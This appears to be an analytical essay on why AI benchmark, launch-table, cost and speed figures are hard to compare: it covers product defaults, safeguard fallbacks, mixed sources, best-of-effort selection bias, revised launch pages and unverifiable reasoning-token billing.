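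Stella Laurenzo gathered more systematic evidence by analysing 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes the company found.

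Logs like these are better evidence than impressions, because they can show when behaviour changed and by how much. They are weaker evidence about the cause. Lower effort, lost reasoning or a change in the work people gave the model could each make it edit sooner.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. The company's own use and evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause of the bug took more than a week. Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, seven weeks after the first change.

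An outsider running benchmarks would probably have done no better. Tests through the API would have shown no difference, since the API had not changed. Tests through Claude Code at its default effort might have detected the first change, but they would almost certainly have missed the bug, because benchmark tasks do not normally sit idle for an hour before resuming. A statistical test for model substitution would also have found nothing, since users were getting the right model.

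Users do leave sessions idle. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open at the time of writing and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. For a developer who works this way, the bug affected ordinary use.

### Product defaults and API settings

The Claude Code case shows why a score obtained through an API may not describe a product built on the same API. The product sets the effort level for each request, adds its own system prompt, controls how much earlier reasoning is kept, and may pass some of the work to another model. InfoQ mentions complaints on Reddit that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expected, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs. Anthropic's explanation did not cover this, and the complaints do not establish how often it happened.

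Testers who run a benchmark through a product therefore need to record the product's version as well as the model's. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code and had resolved all three problems by version 2.1.116. A result labelled only "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" could come from before or after either release.

Even a version number may not tell readers how much reasoning effort the model used. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for models in tools such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Goose. It warns that some of these tools impose a level of reasoning effort or adjust it during the run, and that users and evaluators can neither see nor correct this. It does not say which tools do this. Testers who use those tools may leave out the effort level because they don't know it. A higher score could come from a model that works better in that tool, or from a tool that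 set a higher effort level.

### One model with different safeguards

Safeguards can make two versions of the same model perform differently. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, used the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos.

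The rate is much higher on some benchmarks because they include many of the science questions that classifiers tend to flag. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside testers dealt with this. Through the API, a flagged request produced a refusal, and the tester could retry it with Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, and testers had to search a separate log to see which model had answered.

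Vals AI, an independent testing company, published scores under both rules. With Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and came second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The difference comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers a wider range of work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

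The higher GPQA Diamond score shows what customers get with the fallback turned on, and the lower one shows what they get without it. Neither measures the underlying model's knowledge of science. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, also reported results for only the tasks that Fable had completed by itself. Fable passed 22.8% of those, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This avoids mixing two models, but it removes many science tasks and so changes what the test covers.

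Users can mistake a change in the safeguards for a change in the model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 soon after its launch, and when it came back in July, some users thought it had become less capable. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that a rerun of BridgeBench, an outside benchmark, showed that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### What the safeguards cost on a benchmark

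When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it put both variants in the same table. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

The 5.1-point gap amounts to between three and four of the 66 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so if the errors were independent, the gap would fall just short of the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance. But the variants share a model and attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. Anthropic could also see where the safeguards had been triggered, which is better evidence of the cause than the size of the gap.

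The footnote's wording also suggests that Anthropic may have measured the score with earlier safeguards and released Fable 5.1 with more precise ones. If so, customers may have received a product that would score somewhat higher than 55.8%. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's but to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. Adjustments like this, including any made after release, can change a benchmark score without changing the underlying model.

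Safeguards affect safety results too. In one of Anthropic's tests of whether attackers could manipulate a coding agent, Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. In a test with a stronger attacker, all the successful attacks were against answers from the fallback model, and none were against Fable's own 2,826 answers. Reporting the combined result is reasonable because customers use the combined product, but that result understates Fable's own resistance to attack. Comparing the two models this way is also somewhat unfair to Opus, because the classifiers send it the requests that look most suspicious.

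### Which variant earned the Fable 5.2 scores?

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are another such pair. In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) compared Anthropic's launch table with its notes and found that the cybersecurity and biology scores in Fable's column belong to Mythos, which is available only to approved users. The Opus 5.5 results in those rows were obtained without safeguards.

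The coding and business scores describe Fable itself. They include 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept; 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, another coding test; and 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that one of the two new models leads on 13 of 15 score lines. That count fairly reflects what the underlying model can do, but Mythos holds the cybersecurity and protein-design leads, so Fable users do not get all 13.

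Using Mythos for those rows makes sense if the goal is to measure how capable or dangerous the underlying model is. Fable's classifiers would block many of the tasks, so its score would mostly measure the blocking. A hospital laboratory choosing a model for biology research needs the score with safeguards on, unless it has been approved for Mythos.

Even a model's developer can mislabel results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes corrections, dated two days after publication, that change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The corrections also change the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark from max to high.

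## How are launch tables put together, and what do they disclose?

A launch table usually combines the company's own runs with figures from public leaderboards and rivals' announcements, although it looks like the result of one experiment in which the company tested all the models itself. Four launches in the first days of September 2026 show how this works, because the companies compared many of the same models on the same benchmarks. The launches were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

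### One row from three places

Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of 70 tasks drawn from scientific research. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 64.6% on it, Fable 5.1 52.6%, Claude Opus 5 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Fable 5 21.4%. Only Astra's score seems to be new. Fable 5.1's score also appears in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published two days earlier, and comes from ten attempts at each task. The other three scores match the public leaderboard, for which Terminal-Bench made three attempts at each task.

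Anthropic had also run its two older models itself and got 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5. Either pair of figures would have been reasonable, since the standard error on this test is about 4 points. Mixing the sources did no harm here because Astra's lead is much larger than the standard error.

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) traced other numbers in the same way. OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam contains Anthropic's three scores for Claude models. Its Terminal-Bench 4.0 row at first repeated Anthropic's figures and added Google's figure for Gemini. By September 5, two of those figures had changed. Fable 5 went from 42.0% to 44.5%, which matches the leaderboard. Opus 5 went from 52.3% to 52.6%, which matches neither Anthropic's table nor the leaderboard.

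Google and Meta describe their sources more openly. According to Marie, Google states on its methodology page that scores for other companies' models were reported by those companies unless otherwise noted, and lists the exceptions, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, for which it used the official leaderboard. Meta chooses among its own tests, leaderboards and rivals' published figures.

Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a rival's published score, which can be fairer than rerunning the rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But the comparison can unfairly favor the new model if its developer tests it in the latest harness and searches carefully for good settings, while using whatever scores already exist for its competitors.

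Rerunning rivals' models can also produce scores that differ from the ones the rivals report. OpenAI tested the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations written by doctors, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, whereas Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's scores for the three Claude models were 2.4 to 4.0 points lower than Anthropic's. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 63.4%, which is 2.5 points above Fable 5. Anthropic reports 63.3% for Fable 5, which would reduce Astra's lead to 0.1 points.

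OpenAI's comparison is probably still the better one if the company graded Astra the same way. A strict grader lowers every model's score, so scores from different graders aren't comparable. But a grader might also give higher scores to answers from its own developer's models, which would produce a difference in this direction. The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Three scores for Opus 5 on one benchmark

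OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The main score gives partial credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches. All four launch tables include Claude Opus 5.

| Table | Claude Opus 5 | The company's new model | Version of the test for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 77.9% | August task files, with further fixes |
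| Google | 75.4% | 59.0% | copied from Anthropic |
| Meta | 68.3% | 66.9% | not named in the table |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | 72.6% | offline tasks only, official settings |

The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 explains the first row. Anthropic used the task files from the benchmark's August release, along with later repairs, some of which fixed grading faults that Anthropic had reported. It reran Opus 5 on the new files and warned that the results were not comparable with earlier ones, so it left the cell for GPT-5.6 Sol empty.

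Marie found in Google's methodology page that Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement. According to the software vendor Vellum, Google's table also shows 62.6% for Sol. That is almost the same as the 62.7% in Meta's table, so it probably comes from the older task files. If so, Google published the comparison that Anthropic had declined to make.

The 68.3% for Opus 5 in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* may be an older Anthropic figure. Meta draws on rivals' disclosures, and Anthropic says its August results replace the ones in its Opus 5 system card. If so, the 7-point difference reflects only repairs to the test. It still matters to a customer, because Muse Spark is 1.4 points behind Opus 5 in Meta's table but would be 8.5 points behind the newer figure. On the stricter measure, which requires the agent to pass every checkpoint in a task, Meta's table puts Muse Spark ahead, 32.0% to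 31.4%.

The disagreement over AutomationBench is larger. Anthropic reports 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for Sol, while Meta reports 50.3% and 46.7%. Zapier, which made the benchmark, counts a task as solved only if the agent meets every requirement, and calculates official scores on a private set of tasks. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* also describes a public set of 600 tasks for research and a partial-credit score for finding faults in an agent. The private tasks are somewhat harder than the public ones.

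Anthropic used the official leaderboard. Meta's table gives only the benchmark's name and a three-word description, which leaves several possibilities, the most likely being some form of partial credit. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a variant, AutomationBench-AA, that scores the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any rules. Fable 5 scored 48.6% on that variant and 17.1% on Zapier's leaderboard, so changing the scoring rule can produce a larger gap than the 23 points between Anthropic's and Meta's figures for Opus 5.

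Even companies that seem to use the official version report slightly different scores. OpenAI gives its own model, Sol, 18.1%, while Anthropic gives it 19.6%. Zapier says scores usually vary by less than 1% between runs, so the two figures may come from different effort levels or dates.

An empty cell can also be informative if the company explains it. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. A laboratory would want to know about those refusals, but a reader who took the blanks for missing data would overlook them.

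### 99.9% against 7.8%

The most widely repeated comparison from the Astra launch mixed two harnesses. OpenAI's row for ARC-AGI-3 shows 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. Astra's score comes from the provider harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning, while Sol's comes from the standard harness. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings, but not that Sol ran without them.

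The comparable scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, both in the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage used the mismatched scores without a warning. Matching the harnesses reduces the gap from 92 points to 55, still a very large improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI's own 38.3% for Sol can't serve as the matching score for the provider harness because it comes from the public games.

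### How the Astra page changed

OpenAI published its launch page shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it, and put it back up later that afternoon. The company first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Forlini compared archived copies and found changes to five benchmarks. The last column shows the page as of September 5.

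| Benchmark and model | First version | Republished version | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
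| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Some of the changes helped Astra and some did not. The lower FrontierMath scores widened Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 from about 10 points to about 20. The changes also halved Astra's hallucination rate, although Sol's rate fell by slightly more in percentage points. Sol's higher ExploitBench score and the Claude models' higher health scores narrowed Astra's leads.

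Within two days OpenAI had reversed the changes to three of the benchmarks. The two remaining changes raised Astra's coding score by 0.2 points and its competitors' health scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points. The final page therefore does not look like an attempt to improve Astra's position. It also shows Astra losing on some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where it is almost 8 points behind Fable 5.1. But the most favourable version was online when many people first read about the model.

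The 10-point drop in Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score is probably a difference of only four correct answers. All the scores in that row match whole numbers of problems out of 41, and the model's scores would correspond to 36 correct answers, then 32, then 36 again. OpenAI did not explain why the score changed.

OpenAI gave a specific reason for only one of the five, ExploitBench, saying that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that was not for sale. That number now appears on the page only in a footnote.

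For the rest, OpenAI pointed to the usual noise in evaluations and said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". Different research teams at the company calculate different scores and send them to a central team, so mistakes can enter the table at several points.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get a higher score. They told Forlini that a company can do this quickly and it helps with marketing. They also criticised the system card, the longer technical document that accompanies a model, for not giving the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was larger than chance would produce.

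Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by the changes. He attributed late revisions to "final launch logistics", because the setup behind a score is usually still changing in the last days before a launch. Both accounts fit the archived copies, which record the scores but not the runs that produced them. A dated list of corrections would have helped show which account is right. Anthropic put one at the front of its system card for Fable 5, and Chen wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score.

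Meta, like OpenAI, has made a small change to a published score without announcing it. The trade blog Tenten recorded 49.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 on AutomationBench from Meta's launch card, and Meta's page later showed 49.6%.

### "The maximum at any effort"

OpenAI notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it reports the highest score among runs at different effort levels. This selects the best effort level if the model really does work better at one, but it also tends to favor runs that scored high by chance.

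Suppose a model has six effort levels that are all equally good, with a true score of 70% at each. Chance adds an independent error to each result, with a standard deviation of σ = 2 points. For k such results, the average value of the highest one is

$$\operatorname{E}[\max] = \mu + \sigma m_k, \qquad m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where μ is the true score, φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. The multiplier m is 0.56 for two results, 1.27 for six and 1.54 for ten. The best of six will therefore read about 2 × 1.27, or 2.5 points, too high on average, and the company would publish 72.5%. It would publish a score below 70% only if all six errors were negative, which happens once in 64 times.

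The relevant error here is the variation between runs, because luck in the choice of test questions affects all six levels alike. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found variation of 1.5 points between runs, which would make the best of six single runs 1.9 points too high. Averaging five runs at each level would reduce this bias to about 0.8 points.

The bias also shrinks when the levels really differ. If one effort level is 10 points better than the others, it will almost always score highest, so luck will rarely decide the choice. Picking the maximum misleads most when scores are close. In the provider harness, Astra's six scores on ARC-AGI-3 average 98.3%, and the highest is 99.9%.

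OpenAI seems to have applied the rule to this benchmark late. The draft it sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at max effort. The published page gives 99.9%, the result at high effort. The change is consistent with OpenAI switching from the score at the highest effort level to the highest score at any level. Some of the 1.3-point difference between the two results may be luck.

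A company can legitimately report the score from a model's best setting to show how well a customer could do with the model, as long as the setting is available to customers and the company names it. Anthropic did this for FrontierCode, where Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher levels, the model more often made small unrequested changes, which the benchmark counts as failures. A score at max effort would therefore have understated what customers can get by selecting medium.

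It is also legitimate in a safety test, which aims to find the most a model can do. In either case, the tester can remove the luck by choosing the effort level with one set of runs and measuring the score with a new set.

A comparison needs the same rule for both models. If each score is the best of six and the errors are equally large, the biases cancel out. But if a company reports the best of six for its own model and copies a rival's score at one fixed setting, its model will lead by an average of 2.5 points even when the two are equally good. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8% in OpenAI's table. The Fable score comes from Anthropic's runs at max effort, with 15 attempts at each task, while the Astra score is the best at any effort level. The difference in rules could account for the 2.1-point lead, although the bias would be smaller if OpenAI also averaged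 many attempts.

A launch table can name a reasoning level that customers can't use yet. Meta's table labels the column for its new model "Muse Spark 1.3 (max)", but according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), the version with max reasoning was not part of the launch and would come later.

### What the four companies disclose

Anthropic gives the fullest account of effort and attempts. Unless its system card says otherwise, a Fable 5.1 score is the average of five trials at max effort with the default sampling settings. For earlier models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports Gemini scores as pass@1 with default sampling, averaged over several trials on the smaller benchmarks. For the first Muse Spark in April, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* described a single attempt per problem at the highest effort, with exceptions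 such as 15 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI's launch page rarely gives the number of attempts. One exception is SRE-Bench, which tests how well models reverse-engineer programs. Astra solved 88.0% of its tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

The companies disclose less about the harness. Anthropic says it used Claude Code for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and mini-swe-agent for ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software. Its entry for three versions of SWE-bench gives the number of trials but not the harness. In April, Meta described the tools in its harness and warned that it might not have tuned the setup for other companies' models. OpenAI describes a simple harness that it used for all companies' models in a safety comparison, but names a harness for few of the capability scores. The text of Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* names no harness, and the model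 card refers readers to a separate methodology page.

The input a harness gives a model can matter as much as the tools it provides. On OfficeQA Pro, a test that uses old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as text. Fable 5, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, scored 57.9% when Databricks, the benchmark's maker, had it read the pages as images. Readers can interpret the difference only because Anthropic describes both methods.

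Developers mostly disclose budgets, such as token or time limits, only for particular tests. Anthropic capped each question on Humanity's Last Exam at 1 million tokens and each OSWorld task at 500 steps. Meta said its machines for Terminal-Bench 2.0 had six processor cores and 8 GB of memory. On ExploitGym, a test of attacking known software flaws, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models. It says they are fast enough that this makes little difference, but it gives no score with the limit in place.

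Meta and Anthropic usually name the model that graded a test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Meta used OpenAI's o3-mini in April, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 in September. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 for DRACO, a test of research reports, because the original grader, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available. The DRACO paper showed that changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Even if a company discloses everything about a run, outsiders can't repeat it if another company has since withdrawn the grader.

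Rules for choosing a rival's score can also favour the rival. In April, Meta used the higher of two scores, the one the rival had published and the one from Meta's own test of the rival's model. On coding and agent benchmarks, it instead used the published score if there was one. If both scores were equally accurate and had random errors of 2 points, taking the higher one would add about 1.1 points to the rival's score on average.

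Benchmark papers have similar gaps, and they tend to be worse for agents. In a May 2026 audit, Ghaderi scored twelve papers on how much of the test setup they disclosed. The average was 0.38 out of 1 for agent benchmarks and 0.66 for older benchmarks with fixed questions and answers. Ghaderi was the only auditor, so we don't know how closely a second person would have agreed, and averages from so few papers could change a good deal with a different selection. A lower score for agent benchmarks is plausible, since they have more settings to report, including tools, time limits and memory. These settings can change a score by many points, so the missing details are likely to matter more than for a multiple-choice test.

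## Can claims about token use, speed, cost and usage be checked?

Launch pages also advertise how few tokens a model needs, how fast it works and how little it costs. These figures can change a lot with the configuration even when the score barely changes. Kimi K3 scored almost the same on SWE-Bench Pro V2 in the Pi and mini-swe-agent harnesses, but Dan and colleagues found that it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

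### Where the tokens go

An agent normally resends the conversation so far with every request, so the server takes in the early messages again and again. If the conversation starts with s tokens and each step adds g more, the total input over n requests is

$$ns + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If a run starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, 20 requests use 290,000 input tokens in total and 40 use 980,000. Doubling the number of steps more than triples the input, even if both runs end with the same repair. Harnesses differ in how many steps they lead a model to take, how much text their tools return and how much of the earlier conversation they keep.

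The effect also depends on the model. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three harnesses of the same study. Failed runs also raise the average, because the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median solved run with the same model and harness.

Vats and Golev measured the largest gap, which was 40-fold. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands 841,000 and OpenCode 1.15 million. Goose took 18 turns and OpenCode 22, so nearly all of the gap comes from the tokens recorded per turn.

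Part of the gap probably comes from how the tokens were counted. Goose solved 48% of the tasks, so 28,000 tokens per solved task means about 13,500 per attempt, or 750 per turn. That is implausibly few for a harness that has to send its standing instructions, a set of working procedures and the task with each request. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out some of the input it resends. The paper's confidence intervals can't reveal such an error because they cover only chance in the choice of tasks. OpenHands and OpenCode report their tokens in the same format, and the gap between them is much smaller, at 1.4-fold for one model and 1.8-fold for the other.

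Providers bill and display reused input differently, so *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on a test for general-purpose assistants, uses output tokens as its main measure. The simplest harness used about 65% more output tokens than one that planned before acting.

### From tokens to dollars

The bill depends partly on how much input is reused, because providers store recently processed input (caching) and charge less when the next request repeats it. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for cached input. A million input tokens therefore cost $5.50 if half of them come from the cache and $1.45 if 95% do, excluding a surcharge for storing input in the cache.

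In the tests by Li and colleagues, openJiuwen read 94–99% of its input from the cache, while the other harnesses read 49–77%. The number of requests differed even more. On Terminal-Bench 4, Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi, where it made 2,560 requests, and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it made 11,879. Astra also scored higher in Pi.

A comparison of two models' costs can give a rough idea of how many tokens each used. The Next Web reports that Astra's price per token was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, while its cost per task in Artificial Analysis's launch tests was 75% higher at max effort. The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each type multiplied by the price of that type, added together. If both models used the same mix of types, then

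$$1.75 = 2.5 \times \frac{N_{\text{Astra}}}{N_{\text{Sol}}}, \qquad \frac{N_{\text{Astra}}}{N_{\text{Sol}}} = 0.70$$

so Astra used about 30% fewer tokens.

The assumption about the mix of token types doesn't always hold. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 9 that Astra cost $7.09 per task on a set of coding tests, about 15% more than Sol, and used a third as many tokens as Sol. The same calculation would have given 46% as many (1.15/2.5). Astra's average token must have cost about 3.5 times as much as Sol's, so a larger share of its tokens were of the expensive types, such as output or uncached input. The 30% in the first example is an estimate, which a customer with the token counts would not need.

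Cost comparisons also depend on the date of the price list. The ratio of 2.5 uses Sol's later price of $4 for input and $20 for output, but Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded $5 and $30 when Sol came out in July. A table on Willison's site, *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, uses the July price. In it, one drawing at max effort cost 63 cents with Astra and 49 cents with Sol. At Sol's later price, the same tokens would have cost 32 cents, so Astra would have cost almost twice as much as Sol instead of about 30% more.

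The cost per task also depends on which tests are in the index. Artificial Analysis calculates it as a weighted average over those tests, with separate prices for input, cached input, cache storage, reasoning and answers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*. The 75% figure comes from the version of the index in use at Astra's launch. On a harder version that followed within days, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Sol $1.99, according to Artificial Analysis' September report on GPT-6.1 Sol, although the prices per token were the same. The ratio of Astra's cost to Sol's is then 1.64 instead of 1.75, and the estimated saving in tokens is 34%.

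Headline prices can also understate a price cut. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra's price as 20% lower than its predecessor's, but the price of cached input fell by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. A million input tokens that are 95% cached would therefore cost $0.78 instead of $1.45, a 46% cut.

Companies seldom publish token counts with their cost claims. OpenAI says in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* that its small model Luna beats Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at an "estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower". To check that estimate, a customer would need each model's token counts by type, the share of input that came from the cache, and the date of the prices.

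### Astra's "47% less time"

Speed claims are harder to check than cost claims because token prices are public but server times are not. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives results from "latency simulations" on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, so Astra took about 47% less time.

The word "simulations" suggests that OpenAI calculated the times instead of measuring them. Such a calculation usually uses the number of steps and tokens from real runs and assumes a speed for the model and a duration for each action. Suppose a run has 200 steps, each with 400 output tokens and an action that takes 2 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, each step takes 10 seconds and the whole run takes about 33 minutes. At 100 tokens per second, the run takes 20 minutes. If two models were identical, assuming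 the higher speed for one of them would make it appear to finish in 40% less time.

A customer who wanted to repeat the comparison would need to know the following.

| Setting | What OpenAI's launch page gives |
|---|---|
| Tasks | the August 8 release, offline tasks only |
| Reasoning effort for each model | "maximum at any effort" for scores; no level named |
| Limit on steps | not given |
| Tools (screen only, or also a command line) and batching of actions | not given |
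| Model that plays the user | not given |
| Assumed model speed, and standard or fast mode | not given |
| Assumed time per action, including waiting | not given |
| Whether the time is a mean or a median, and how failed runs count | not given |

Each of the missing settings could change the result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, ran agents with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. A lower limit cuts off the slowest runs and so shortens the average run. Some tasks require the agent to ask a simulated user, played by a language model, for missing information. *LongHorizon-Harness* used a Qwen model as that user. It also let its agent run shell commands, which can each replace dozens of clicks, while agents in most official baseline runs can only click and type.

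Batching tool calls can save time because an agent waits only once for calls that run in parallel. In *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI counted "tool yields", the number of times a model stops to wait for tools, because it considered them a better guide to speed than the number of tool calls. For example, six calls run in two parallel groups count as two yields.

The effort setting may matter most. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra took 19.2 minutes per task on its index at max effort and 9.4 at xhigh, the next level down, while its score fell only from 57 to 55. Lowering the effort by one level cut the time by 51%, slightly more than the 47% OpenAI claims for changing the model. If the two OSWorld figures come from different effort levels, some of that 47% may come from the effort setting.

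A simulation can easily leave out the time an agent waits on a tool call beyond the tool's own running time. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection of records from coding agents, covers 338,000 timed tool calls in OpenAI's Codex. The calls took 598.6 hours from the agent's side, but the tools ran for only 470.1 of those hours. The extra delay averaged 1.38 seconds per call, but the median was 0.16 seconds, so a minority of calls account for most of it. At the average rate, the delay would add about 7 minutes to a run with 300 calls. Computer use involves different tools, so the delay there could be larger or smaller.

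Simulating run times instead of measuring them removes the effect of busy servers. If the simulation uses the same assumptions for both models, an error in those assumptions also partly cancels out of the ratio, so the 47% figure is more likely to hold for a customer than the 40-minute figure. Independent evidence also suggests that Astra needs fewer steps. On a test of office work, Artificial Analysis found that Astra used 24 turns per task and Sol used 45, although Astra's rating on that test was lower. This makes the direction of OpenAI's claim believable but doesn't confirm its size.

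OpenAI's other speed claim for Astra combines the effects of a new model and an updated harness. OpenAI reports that Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as "the current GPT-5.6 Sol experience", but Astra ran in an updated version of the Codex harness. Someone who already has that version and only switches models should see a smaller speedup.

### Paying for reasoning nobody can see

A customer who calls a reasoning model through an API sees the answer and the number of output tokens billed, which includes the hidden reasoning. In the drawing comparison on Willison's site, OpenAI billed 1,906 output tokens for an Astra picture at low effort and 12,638 for one at max. Customers can count the tokens in the picture file. If the max-effort file came to 2,000 tokens, they would have to trust OpenAI that the model produced the other 10,638, that those tokens had something to do with the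 picture, and that the server applied the effort level they chose.

Even with an accurate token count, customers can't tell whether they needed the reasoning. Sun and colleagues call reasoning a credence good, the economists' term for a service, like many car repairs, where the buyer can't judge even afterwards how much was necessary. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, one level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For Sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Almost half of that increase was for input, because the runs grew from about 15 requests to 28. Customers can see those requests, but the part they can't see is in the output charge. Sun and colleagues argue that providers should make reasoning charges verifiable.

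Researchers have proposed several kinds of audit, each covering a different part of the bill. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) covers text the customer can read, but not reasoning that the provider withholds. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way, so a provider could report more tokens than its model produced. An auditor can detect this statistically by sending repeated requests. In experiments with open-weight models and simulated misreporting, the method needed fewer than about 70 replies to detect it, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider.

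*CoIn* (2025) addresses hidden reasoning, but it needs the provider's cooperation. The provider computes a digital fingerprint of each hidden token and combines the fingerprints into a structure that it can't later change without being detected. An auditor checks the token count against the bill, then samples parts of the reasoning to see whether they relate to the question and the answer. In tests, this caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. It works best against padding unrelated to the task. If a model reasoned at needless length, its tokens would still be relevant and the count would be correct.

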